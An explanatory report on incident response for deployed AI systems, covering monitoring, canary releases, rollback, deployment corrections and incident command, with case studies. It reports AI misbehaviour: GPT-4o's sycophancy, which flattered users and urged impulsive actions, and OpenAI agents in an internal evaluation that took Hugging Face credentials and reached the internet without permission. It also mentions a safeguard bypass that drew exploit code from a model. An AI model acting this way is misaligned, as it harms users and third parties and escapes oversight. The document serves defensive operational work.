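# Incident response for deployed AI systems: coordinating incident teams with routine monitoring, release and rollback

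## How is a deployed AI system controlled day to day, and when does a problem become an incident?

Incident response is the work of containing a failure, limiting the harm and getting back to normal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines it in much those terms for AI, and separates it from incident reporting, which means formally notifying a government authority. (The Forum is an industry body. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

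A deployed AI system is a model together with its prompts, safety filters, tools and serving infrastructure, in use by customers or by the developer's own staff. Changes to the parts around the model can make the system worse. In spring 2026, three such changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, worse for many users.

On-call engineers, release owners, monitoring staff and safety reviewers run the system day to day. Together they make up standing operations. In a serious incident, the developer also forms a temporary incident team. Its incident commander directs the response, regardless of their usual rank. Both groups can change the system, and they often have different information about it.

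### One update, from approval to full release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes each step. Researchers started with a trained base model, tuned it on example answers, and then ran reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The new version combined several changes, including a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

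The candidate then went through deployment gates, which are checks that a change must pass before it reaches users or a larger share of them. OpenAI ran the model on fixed test sets for areas such as maths, coding and chat. Experienced model designers talked with it at length. Safety evaluations could block a launch, though they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, giving a few users the new version and looking at their ratings and usage.

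The test results looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with whatever they say, so it had no measurement to support the testers' concern. OpenAI launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Staff watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began rolling back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they had to keep the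 service stable.

Each step normally has an owner. The researchers who trained the candidate are responsible for it until it reaches the gates, safety reviewers decide whether it passes the safety gate, and a release owner decides whether to ship it and how fast to expand the rollout. Once the change is live, on-call engineers monitor it. This division of labour is generic, and OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout without identifying which role made the launch decision.

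Between the last gate and full release, careful developers use a staged rollout. They release a change to a small share of traffic, called the canary, and widen it as long as the measurements stay acceptable. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty release that fails 20% of the requests it receives. Releasing it to only 5% of traffic instead of all traffic reduces the overall failure rate from 20% to 1% (0.05 × 0.20). Engineers compare the canary's error rate with that of the remaining traffic, and they pause and roll back if the gap is too wide.

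These controls depend on measuring the right thing. Failed requests are easy to count, but user approval can hide a problem. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect a canary that mainly measured approval, and a flattering model does well on that measure. Time is also a constraint. As Google points out, a team that releases daily cannot run each canary for a week, and some measures take longer than others to show anything.

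### Monitoring and on-call duty

Monitoring is the continuous collection and display of measurements from a running system. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends measuring four things in any user-facing service: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors, and saturation (how close the machines are to capacity). When a measurement crosses a set limit, the monitoring software sends an alert. Low-priority alerts become tickets or emails, while urgent ones become pages, which ring someone's phone at any hour.

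An on-call engineer agrees to be ready to work on the live system within minutes. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. The 5-minute figure follows from companies' promises about availability. A service that must be up 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter. The engineer works out what is wrong, tries to fix it, and calls in other people as needed. The same engineer may also vet software releases during business hours, so one person can be responsible for both responding to alarms and some of the release checks.

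Answering pages takes up staff time, and people who get too many start to skim them and miss the real one. Google therefore advises against alerting anyone merely because "something seems a bit weird", except in some security work. This is sound advice for a web server but hard to apply to a language model, since OpenAI's testers had little more to go on than a sense that the model was "slightly off".

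### Declaring an incident

The on-call engineer deals with most problems without anyone else hearing of them. As the term is used here, a problem becomes an incident when someone with the authority to do so decides that routine handling is no longer enough and declares an incident. An incident team then forms. Google's *Managing Incidents* recommends declaring an incident if the fix needs a second team, customers can see the outage, or the problem is still unsolved after an hour of concentrated analysis.

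Declaring an incident usually includes assigning a severity level, which determines who must join the response and how quickly. Severity is harder to grade for AI than for servers. Guidance on AI incidents from Microsoft's security group compares a model that gives wrong medical information with one that gets trivia wrong. The fault may be the same, but the severity depends on who was relying on the answer.

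Great Circle's *When to declare an incident* (2026) recommends that whoever notices a problem raise the alarm and let an on-call incident commander decide whether it is an incident, how bad it is and whom to page. It also warns managers not to try to drive down the number of incidents, since staff then stop declaring them. Google's *Incident Response* also favours declaring incidents "early and often". Teams can do this and still keep pages few, because a false page wakes someone up, while a team that declares early and then finds a simple fix can just close the incident.

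Google's engineers wrote parts of this guidance in 2015, with services like Search and Gmail in mind, and the three tests fit AI behaviour rather badly. The sycophantic GPT-4o caused no outage for customers to see, and the one-hour test only helps once somebody is already analysing the problem, which may not happen for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the first of three bugs entered its Claude service on 5 August and that users began complaining early that month. Staff could not tell these complaints from the usual ones, and they opened an investigation only in late August. Anthropic eventually ran a formal incident for bad answers rather than downtime, which closed on 17 September according to its status-page notice, *Model output quality* (2025). A developer could reasonably add a fourth test to Google's three, such as a rise in complaints about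 behaviour that lasts several days and has no known cause.

### Five kinds of incident, and who hears first

An outage is the simplest kind of incident: the system stops answering or returns errors. When OpenAI's servers began losing their network connections late on 9 June 2025, alerts from several services immediately went to the engineering team, according to OpenAI's write-up. Automated monitoring detects outages well, so the on-call engineers are nearly always the first to know.

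Developers tend to learn of degraded or harmful behaviour from their users. For example, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the tool's problems in 2026 to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort to make the tool faster. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions, but a bug cleared it on every turn, so the tool lost the record of why it was doing things. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code. The caching bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the short-answer instruction, and only a broader set of tests, run afterwards, showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic reversed the last change on 20 April and says users' reports let it find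 the faults. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some had accused the company of "gaslighting" its customers.

In a misuse incident, the system works as built, but a user uses it to cause harm. Suppose someone finds a phrasing that gets past the safety filter and makes the model write dangerous instructions, then posts the trick online. Server measurements stay normal, so the staff who review abuse reports and filter results are likely to notice first. Microsoft adds that plain-language interfaces let untrained people do complex things, which increases the number of people who could misuse the system.

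A security breach is when someone gets into systems or data without permission, and the security team handles it. In July 2026 intruders took credentials from the production servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July.

The intruders turned out to be AI agents (models carrying out long tasks with tools) that OpenAI was running, so the intrusion was also an unauthorised action by an agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards. No customer was using them, and the case does not show how often agents in public use do such things, but it does show how confusing this kind of incident is for the people handling it. A related problem first appeared to OpenAI on 4 July as an outage of an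 internal software service, and the company opened a security incident the next day. The leaders of that response did not know that in late May another internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. An agent's unauthorised action can show up as an outage, a security alert or an odd transcript, so no single team can be expected to notice it first.

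### What differs from ordinary software

A model can answer every request on time and still behave badly. Google described a similar problem in ordinary services, where a server can return a "success" code with the wrong content, and noted that only end-to-end tests of the whole system would detect it. For a language model, the wrong content may be a fluent, friendly and mostly correct answer. In 2025, Anthropic's benchmarks and deployments to small canary groups both missed faults in Claude, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When a faulty code change raised error rates at OpenAI on 9 July 2025, engineers rolled it back within the hour (OpenAI, *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search*, 2025), but Anthropic's first bug began on 5 August and wasn't fixed until 4 September.

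A language model also computes a probability for each possible next word and picks one partly at random, so identical requests may get different answers even when nothing is broken. One of the 2025 bugs was in this step. A shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on unrelated things such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's privacy rules also restrict engineers' access to what users write, especially when the user has not sent it in as feedback, so engineers could not simply look up the bad conversations.

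Anthropic's three faults of 2025 were infrastructure bugs that its engineers could repair. Microsoft therefore overstates the contrast when it locates the root cause of an AI failure in a probability distribution and that of an ordinary failure in a faulty line of code. Microsoft's description fits the sycophancy case better, since OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, together made the model sycophantic. In either case, a single clean test after the repair is weak evidence that the problem is fixed, so Microsoft's advice to keep watching for a while under varied conditions seems right.

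An agent can also damage systems whose owners never agreed to use it, as happened to Hugging Face, whereas a failing web server hurts the people who depend on it. Switching the agent off does not recover any credentials it has taken.

### Two groups with their hands on one system

An incident team wants the system to stay the same or change in one deliberate way, but the job of standing operations is to keep changing it. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* mentions up to 70 launches a week, counting any new code that users can notice. At that pace, about 200 launches would happen while a team spent three weeks investigating a quality fault. In Google's experience, new software or new settings trigger most incidents.

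In August 2025, a bug at Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong type of server. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, when complaints were already increasing, staff made a routine change to how they spread traffic across machines. Two days later, in the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong type of server. Anthropic says it did not immediately connect the jump in complaints with the routine change.

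Colleagues who try to help can also make an outage worse. In a fictional but realistic example from Google, an engineer named Malcolm deploys a change during an outage without telling the person in charge, and brings down the servers that were still running. Google's rule is that only the operations team working under the incident commander should modify the system during an incident. Even that team's changes can cause errors if they conflict with existing settings. In one undated outage, OpenAI's responders moved capacity between service tiers to relieve the pressure, but the moved machines had incompatible settings, which caused a few more errors.

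Automated controls can also interfere with each other. On 4 March 2026, a protective mechanism at OpenAI had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to models. Other automated software kept queuing adjustments during the pause, using out-of-date information about the system. When the pause ended, all the queued changes ran at once and took many model servers out of service, and customers had about half an hour of errors and delays (OpenAI, 2026). If an incident team pauses releases while other engineers keep preparing them, changes to a safety filter or model version can likewise all take effect at once when the pause ends.

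## What can a developer roll back or switch off, and what does that leave unrepaired?

A developer can respond to a misbehaving model without switching it off by blocking certain users, removing a tool, tightening a filter or restoring an earlier version. These are all deployment corrections, actions that limit or withdraw a model after deployment. They can take anywhere from minutes to a day or more. None of them undoes what the model has already done outside the developer's own systems.

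### The range of deployment corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out the idea for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argued that tests before release will not catch every danger. A model can also become more dangerous while it is in use, because people keep finding ways to get more out of it, for example by giving it tools or running it in a loop. Much of their list comes from earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues, and a US government guide to computer security incidents inspired their stages. What they added was a single plan for restricting a live model quickly. They sort the corrections into five classes:

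- Restrictions on users: blocking particular people or groups, or cutting off everyone except an approved list.
- Limits on frequency: capping the number of prompts, of calls to other software, of users, or of applications built on the model.
- Restrictions on capability: filtering outputs, shortening the stretch of text the model can work with, or stopping customers from fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data).
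- Restrictions on use: banning high-stakes applications, or keeping the model away from tools such as a web browser.
- Shutdown: withdrawing the model from the market, cutting power to its machines, destroying it, or barring its return until independent reviewers approve.

Developers can combine these measures. In one hypothetical scenario, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users find that their agents can now run continuously. Some use them to destabilise a small country's government. Without changing the model, the company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, then lifts it again several months later.

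This scheme has no separate class for rollback, which returns a system or one part of it to an earlier version. O'Brien and colleagues mention it only under shutdown, where they note that a developer may have to withdraw older versions too if it cannot tell whether going back would solve the problem. They were thinking mainly of dangerous capabilities and misuse, where an older version may be no safer. The lack of a rollback class is a real gap because rollback is the obvious thing to try when a developer's own update has gone wrong.

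The plan has four stages. In preparation, the developer decides what would trigger a correction and who may order it, writes the possibility of a correction into customers' contracts, and arranges a fallback for them. In monitoring, it watches how the model behaves and how people use it, and passes worrying cases to someone who can decide what to do. In execution, it chooses a correction, applies it, and tells customers and the authorities. In recovery and follow-up, it repairs the model, restores service and reviews what went wrong.

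All of this depends on the developer controlling access to the model. If the developer has published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with enough hardware can use to run it), most of the restrictions are unenforceable, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also warns developers to be careful about partners who hold the weights. In 2023 it could illustrate its plan only with invented scenarios and a few early withdrawals, so the plan is a reasonable but untested proposal. Later cases give a better idea of how corrections work in practice.

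### Reversing one part at a time

A deployed AI system has several parts, and a developer can usually change one and leave the others alone.

Engineers roll back the weights by loading an older checkpoint (a copy saved at one point in training) onto the machines that serve users. On a big service this can take a day, as it did with GPT-4o. Rolling back also removes any improvements in the newer checkpoint. The April 2025 GPT-4o update included changes meant to improve the use of memory and fresher data, and users presumably lost those along with the flattery.

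Replacing a faulty model's weights does not change models already fine-tuned from it or remove stored notes about users. ChatGPT can save notes about a user and bring them into later conversations, and OpenAI found that this memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Notes saved while the faulty version was in use remain until someone clears them. A model that a customer fine-tuned from the faulty version has its own weights, so O'Brien and colleagues list withdrawing fine-tuned versions as a separate correction.

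The system prompt is only text, so engineers can change it much faster. But an instruction affects every conversation, including those that had no problem, as Anthropic found with its short-answer instruction. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it works against a tendency without removing it.

Safety filters are often classifiers, smaller models that check requests and answers and block the ones that look harmful. Engineers can make an existing classifier stricter by changing its blocking threshold, which should be quick, or train a new one, which takes longer. Either way, the filter will probably block more harmless requests, and the model behind it can still produce harmful output if someone gets past the filter. Rolling back a filter makes sense mainly when the new filter is the problem, for instance because it blocks legitimate customers, but doing so reopens any gap the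 filter had closed.

Tool permissions determine what an agent can do beyond producing text. If the developer runs the tools, it can sometimes withdraw one just by changing a setting. If customers run them, the developer can stop the model from calling a tool but has no control over the customers' software. An agent that loses a tool partway through a job may leave it unfinished, with some files moved and others not. Withdrawing a tool also doesn't recall emails the agent has already sent or remove code it has already published.

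Routing determines which machines and which model version handle a request. Engineers can start redirecting traffic within minutes, which often relieves users before anyone has repaired the fault. The fault remains on the machines that the traffic has left, and the healthy machines have to carry the extra load. If the traffic goes to a different model, software that customers built around the first one may no longer work properly.

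Serving code, the ordinary software that passes requests to the model and returns its answers, is usually the easiest part to roll back. OpenAI reversed a faulty change within an hour in July 2025. Two much worse outages show that engineers must be able to reach the controls and that the old code must suit the requests now arriving.

### The GPT-4o update: prompt first, weights second

OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 update was a rollback that worked. Before the launch, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it was not on testers' explicit list of things to look for, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also expected the update to be subtle. It made no advance announcement and put little in the release notes, so users who noticed a difference had little evidence that the model had changed.

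OpenAI sensibly changed the system prompt first, which contained much of the harm before anyone fully understood the cause. The rollback then removed the version whose training had gone wrong. OpenAI could roll back without a full explanation because the old version had been serving the same users until the previous Thursday, so there was good reason to expect it to work. The company was still investigating on 2 May, several days after the old version was back.

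The first users had the sycophantic model for about five days before the rollback finished. OpenAI says that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, at a time when many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Restoring the old weights does not help anyone who has already acted on the model's advice.

The rollback also left the release process as it was, so OpenAI had to change that separately. It promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the only evidence is testers' judgement, to add tests for sycophancy before deployment, and to let some users opt in to trying new versions early. OpenAI called the older model "more balanced" but evidently did not think it good enough, since it also planned to refine its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

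### December 2024: locked out of the controls

On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or ran badly for more than four hours. Engineers found the cause almost immediately but could not reach it to make a fix.

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, groups of machines managed by Kubernetes software. Each cluster has a data plane, which does the work for users, and a control plane, through which engineers add and remove software. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) traces the outage to a new telemetry service, which collects measurements about the clusters. The service made every machine send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and each request took more work to handle in a larger cluster. OpenAI had seen no problem when it tried the service on a test cluster the day before, but in the largest clusters thousands of machines sent these requests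 at once and overwhelmed the control plane.

Users did not notice immediately. Services look up each other's addresses through DNS, which needed the control plane to work. Each machine kept a temporary copy of recent addresses, so services could still find each other until those copies expired over the next 20 minutes, which hid the damage while the rollout continued. According to OpenAI's timeline, the change began reaching clusters at 2:51 pm Pacific time. Alerts went off at 3:13 pm. At 3:16 pm, engineers identified the cause and customers began to have trouble. The rollout continued until 3:20 pm.

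The repair should have been easy, since all they had to do was remove the new service. But they needed the control plane to remove it, and the control plane was too overloaded to respond. So they tried three workarounds at once:

- They shrank the clusters to reduce the number of requests.
- They blocked network access to the control plane so that no more expensive requests could arrive.
- They gave the control plane more computing capacity, so that it could work through the backlog and accept the fix.

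From 3:27 pm they also moved traffic to clusters that still worked. The first affected cluster recovered at 4:36 pm and the last at 7:38 pm. Some took longer because many services hit resource limits when they came back and downloaded what they needed at the same time.

*Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024), a Surfing Complexity blog post about the outage, argues that engineers should study the connections between components as well as the components themselves. This seems right, because a check on the telemetry service alone would have found little wrong with it. OpenAI did check how much processing power and memory the service used, but nobody had checked the load it would put on the control plane.

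OpenAI's planned remedies included "break-glass" access, an emergency route to the control plane that works when the normal one fails. It also planned to release bad changes on purpose to test whether its systems detect and reverse them. Any developer could test its off switch the same way. A switch that depends on the servers it is meant to stop may fail when they do. Engineers who use the company's own model to diagnose faults would have a similar problem if the model itself had broken.

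### Knight Capital: when the old version was the dangerous one

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, provides a clear example of a rollback that made things worse, although its case did not involve AI. The details come from a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

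Knight's automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

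In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight servers, but a technician missed one. No one else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

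On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million and later paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

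While this was going on, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Most engineers would try this, because the code was only days old and the trouble had started on its first morning of use. But orders with the reused flag were still coming in, and without the new code, those seven servers ran Power Peg too. The SEC gave no figure for how much this added to the loss.

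Staff had restored the old code without restoring the conditions in which it had been harmless. Developers could make the same mistake with a language model. A developer might release a new model with a looser output filter because the new model refuses dangerous requests by itself. If the developer then rolls back only the weights, the old model will run behind a filter designed for the new one. Developers should therefore roll back a model, its prompts and its filters together, or at least test the resulting combination before relying on it.

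Knight also missed an earlier warning in the 97 automated emails its systems sent staff from about 8:01 am, an hour and a half before the market opened. The emails mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, the firm had no automatic limit that would have stopped the router, and its technology staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses from growing, whatever the cause, but would not have undone the trades already made.

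### Claude Fable 5: a withdrawal ordered from outside

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, neither was available.

The US Commerce Department issued the order, a US official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with senior officials.

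The government's directive officially required Anthropic to cut off only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those on its own staff. This is a restriction on users in the scheme of O'Brien and colleagues, who had pointed out that such restrictions depend on being able to identify users. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company suspended both models for everybody.

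Cutting access took several steps. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* puts the arrival of the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's status page carried a notice of the suspension at 00:50 UTC, about three and a half hours later, according to a copy in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026). (The access itself may have ended earlier.)

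Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also sold Fable 5 through two platforms. AWS (2026) describes one that Anthropic operates and another, Amazon Bedrock, that keeps customers' data within AWS's own infrastructure. For Bedrock, Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) records that AWS posted its notice at 01:26 UTC, 36 minutes after Anthropic's. AWS cooperated at once, but with a slower or less willing partner, people could still use a model after its developer had withdrawn it.

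Customers who had built on Fable 5 then had to adjust their own products. Notion, which makes note-taking and office software, disabled the model about two hours after Anthropic's notice and moved customers' agents to the older Claude Opus 4.8, as Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) shows. Notion's incident stayed open for almost 19 days.

Whether the withdrawal prevented any harm is in dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, some from other companies, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit. If so, the suspension removed little that an attacker could not get elsewhere. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

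The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this on X, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July and to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry slightly later.

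Restoration, the decision to return a stopped system to service, came with conditions, and the restored system differed somewhat from the one users had lost. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. The company admits that the classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days some users complained that coding tasks were more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions. Switching the model off had left the bypass unrepaired, so Anthropic needed the new classifier to address it. The company expects people to find other bypasses.

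### Choosing between rollback, restriction and shutdown

Rollback is a safe first move when a recent change probably caused the problem, the older version worked well until then, and nothing else depends on the new one. Engineers also need a way to roll back that still works during the failure. If the problem started soon after the change, that is often enough evidence to roll back, and waiting for a full diagnosis can allow more harm.

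Since Knight's staff also had good reason to suspect a recent change, it helps to try a rollback on a small part of the system first. If they had removed the new code from one server and watched it for a minute or two, they would probably have seen the runaway orders start there. The canary method is as useful for a rollback as for a release. Meanwhile, a change freeze, which temporarily blocks all changes the incident team has not approved, keeps routine releases from interfering.

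Restriction is better when no release caused the problem. If users have discovered a new trick, it may well work on the previous version too, so a rollback would take the improvements away from everyone without stopping the misuse. Blocking the users responsible, limiting the number of requests or tightening a filter addresses the problem more directly, without affecting most customers, provided that the developer knows who its users are. That can be difficult because many people reach a model through another company's application. Restriction can also give the developer time, as OpenAI's prompt change did before the rollback.

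Shutdown is better when serious, irreversible harm is continuing and the team does not know the cause or cannot keep up with it. Knight lost about $10 million on average for each minute its router ran. O'Brien and colleagues describe a less clear-cut case, in which attackers get past a model's filters faster than the company can repair them and obtain instructions for an airborne form of rabies. The company considers keeping approved customers online, but withdraws the model completely because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. For failures this fast, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that some restrictions should trigger automatically, with people still able to act when the automatic checks miss something.

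The main argument against shutting down a model is the harm to customers. O'Brien and colleagues mention two early models that their makers withdrew quickly, Microsoft's Tay after 16 hours and Meta's Galactica after three days. Few people depended on either, and O'Brien's team feared that companies would hesitate more once their models were part of many other products. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, yet Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and Notion had already built it into its agents. Even a new model can therefore be hard to withdraw. Notion could switch to Opus 4.8 within hours because Anthropic was still running it. A developer that retires its old models as soon as it has new ones will have no substitute to offer such customers, and may have nothing to roll back to.

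## Who takes command in an incident, and who still owns the system?

During a serious incident, several people may think they should choose between rollback, restriction and shutdown. The on-call engineer has the controls open, the release owner knows what changed last, safety reviewers understand the harm, and executives will have to answer for the result. Many technology companies settle this with the Incident Command System (ICS), a method that began in firefighting and puts one person in charge of the response. The developer should decide separately, before anything goes wrong, how much control over the deployed system that person gets.

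### How the Incident Command System works

Firefighters in California developed the Incident Command System (ICS) in the 1970s, after a summer of fires too big for any one fire company. *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises* (Ansell and Keller, 2014) describes how crews from many jurisdictions struggled to act as one organisation. Google's account dates the system to 1968. City fire services in the United States adopted it in the 1980s, according to Firehouse's *Introduction to Incident Management System*. The federal government now requires its own agencies to use ICS, as well as any other agency that takes federal money to prepare for emergencies.

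The senior officer arriving at a fire becomes the incident commander. Four sections can report to the commander:

- Operations does the hands-on work, such as putting out the fire.
- Planning keeps track of the situation and works out what the response will need next.
- Logistics supplies people, equipment, food and communications.
- Finance and administration records hours, costs and claims.

Three more officers handle public information, safety and liaison with other organisations. A small fire needs few of these people, so responders add units as it grows and drop them as it shrinks.

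Unity of command means that everyone has one boss during an incident and every line of reporting ends with one commander. Command can pass to a more experienced officer who arrives later, but only one person holds it at a time. At an AI developer, an engineer who normally answers to a product manager would answer only to the incident team while working on the incident.

Span of control is the number of people or units one manager supervises. The usual rule of thumb is about five, and no more than seven. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had no such limit when it responded to the 2003 SARS outbreak. It started with nine teams and added more as new problems came up, until one leadership group was overseeing 15 teams and several ad hoc groups.

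Unified command is for incidents in which several organisations each have legal responsibility, so none can give orders to the rest. Their leaders form a joint command, agree on one set of objectives and send orders through a single head of operations, so the people doing the work still get one set of instructions.

A commander often has no authority over the place where the incident is happening. The official who does, such as the supervisor of a national forest, can sign a delegation of authority. This letter gives the commander limited powers and sets objectives, priorities and constraints, such as a spending limit or a list of actions that need the official's approval. The official remains responsible for the forest throughout, can change the terms, and takes the powers back when the incident team leaves.

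An AI developer could write a similar letter before any incident occurs. The head of engineering might let any incident commander freeze releases, redirect traffic and restore any version that served customers in the past month, but require the commander to call a named executive before withdrawing a model from everyone. The usual owners would still own the system during an incident, and the commander would have temporary control over parts of it, within known limits.

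### Google's version for software

The method reached software companies partly through people who had used it to fight fires. An O'Reilly book describes a meeting in autumn 2012 between its authors, who came from the fire service, and engineers who kept large social media sites running. Google's version, called Incident Management at Google, has an incident commander, an operations lead and a communications lead, and Google's earlier guidance adds a planning role. It has no separate section for logistics or finance, and the planner's duties include ordering dinner.

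At Google, the person who declares an incident usually takes command and holds every role they have not given to someone else, whereas in the fire service command goes to a senior officer. The commander doesn't need to be the best engineer present. Microsoft gives the same advice for AI incidents, where the commander's job is to weigh what different experts report and make sure everyone knows who decides.

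Google's rule that only the operations team may modify the system during an incident affects routine operations most. It limits how many people can change the system at once, but the person who normally runs the system can be one of them. In Google's example of a well-run outage, the on-call engineer, Mary, keeps control of the system and asks a colleague, Sabrina, to take command. When two more engineers join later, Sabrina tells them to put Mary's tasks first and to keep Mary informed of anything else they do. At an AI developer, the rule should also cover the automated software that moves capacity or widens releases.

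The person in the planning role also tracks how the system has departed from its normal state, so that someone can restore it afterwards. This is easy to neglect in an AI incident, where the team may take several reasonable temporary steps, such as adding a line to the system prompt, tightening a filter, blocking some accounts and sending part of the traffic to an older model. If nobody keeps a list of these changes, the ordinary owners get back a system that differs from their records, and the next fault will be harder to find.

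Command can change hands during a long incident. Google tells the outgoing commander to say explicitly that the new commander is now in charge, and to stay on the call until that person confirms it.

An outage in Google's Kubernetes service shows both the value and the limits of the method. Customers in Europe could no longer create new clusters, and Zara, the on-call engineer in London, declared an incident at 7:06 am. Zara became commander by default but did not set up a formal structure, and for about two hours a handful of people investigated separately. By 9:10 a dozen people were in the chat channel and communication was getting difficult. Zara then handed command to Il-Seong, a more experienced colleague in Seattle, earlier than the normal shift change, and became operations lead. Il-Seong appointed people to the other roles and gave each possible repair an owner.

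The outage still lasted 6 hours and 40 minutes and involved on-call engineers from six teams. According to Google's review, responders had a good idea where the fault was by 9:56 and could have ended the outage by 10:00 if they had restored all the software images to a version known to work. They had no tool that made this easy, so better command could not have given them the quickest fix. Google also says that managed incidents end faster, which is plausible, but its guidance gives no figures to support this.

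### When the incident team takes over the controls

An incident team can temporarily block everyone else from changing the affected system and make every change itself. The team then knows exactly what has changed and when. It can act without persuading anyone, and well-meaning colleagues can't undo its repairs. This approach also works when the company can no longer rely on its normal accounts or channels.

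A general incident team that takes over a system may not know it well enough. Google found even its Kubernetes outage hard to diagnose because the work depended on specialists, and language models have specialists too, such as the people who know how a filter behaves with a particular prompt. If the team locks them out, it may break something they would have warned about. A long takeover also stops ordinary maintenance, so small faults elsewhere in the system wait until the team has dealt with the big one.

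A takeover suits a security breach in which a person or an AI agent has obtained staff credentials, because defenders then cannot easily tell an engineer's routine changes from an intruder's. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents took credentials from Hugging Face's production servers, and a customer's agent could conceivably do the same to a developer. The security team should suspend normal access, issue new credentials to a few people and allow only them to make changes. That group should include at least one of the usual engineers, because someone in it has to know what the controls do.

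### When the incident team directs the owners

The commander can instead decide what needs to happen and leave each system's owner to do it with their own tools. In mid-2015 lightning hit the power grid near a Google data centre in Belgium four times within two minutes. Most servers switched to backup batteries, but trays of disks lost power, and customers' virtual machines (computers simulated in software) had trouble reading and writing data. The on-call engineer for disk storage took command because the storage team could see most clearly how customers were affected.

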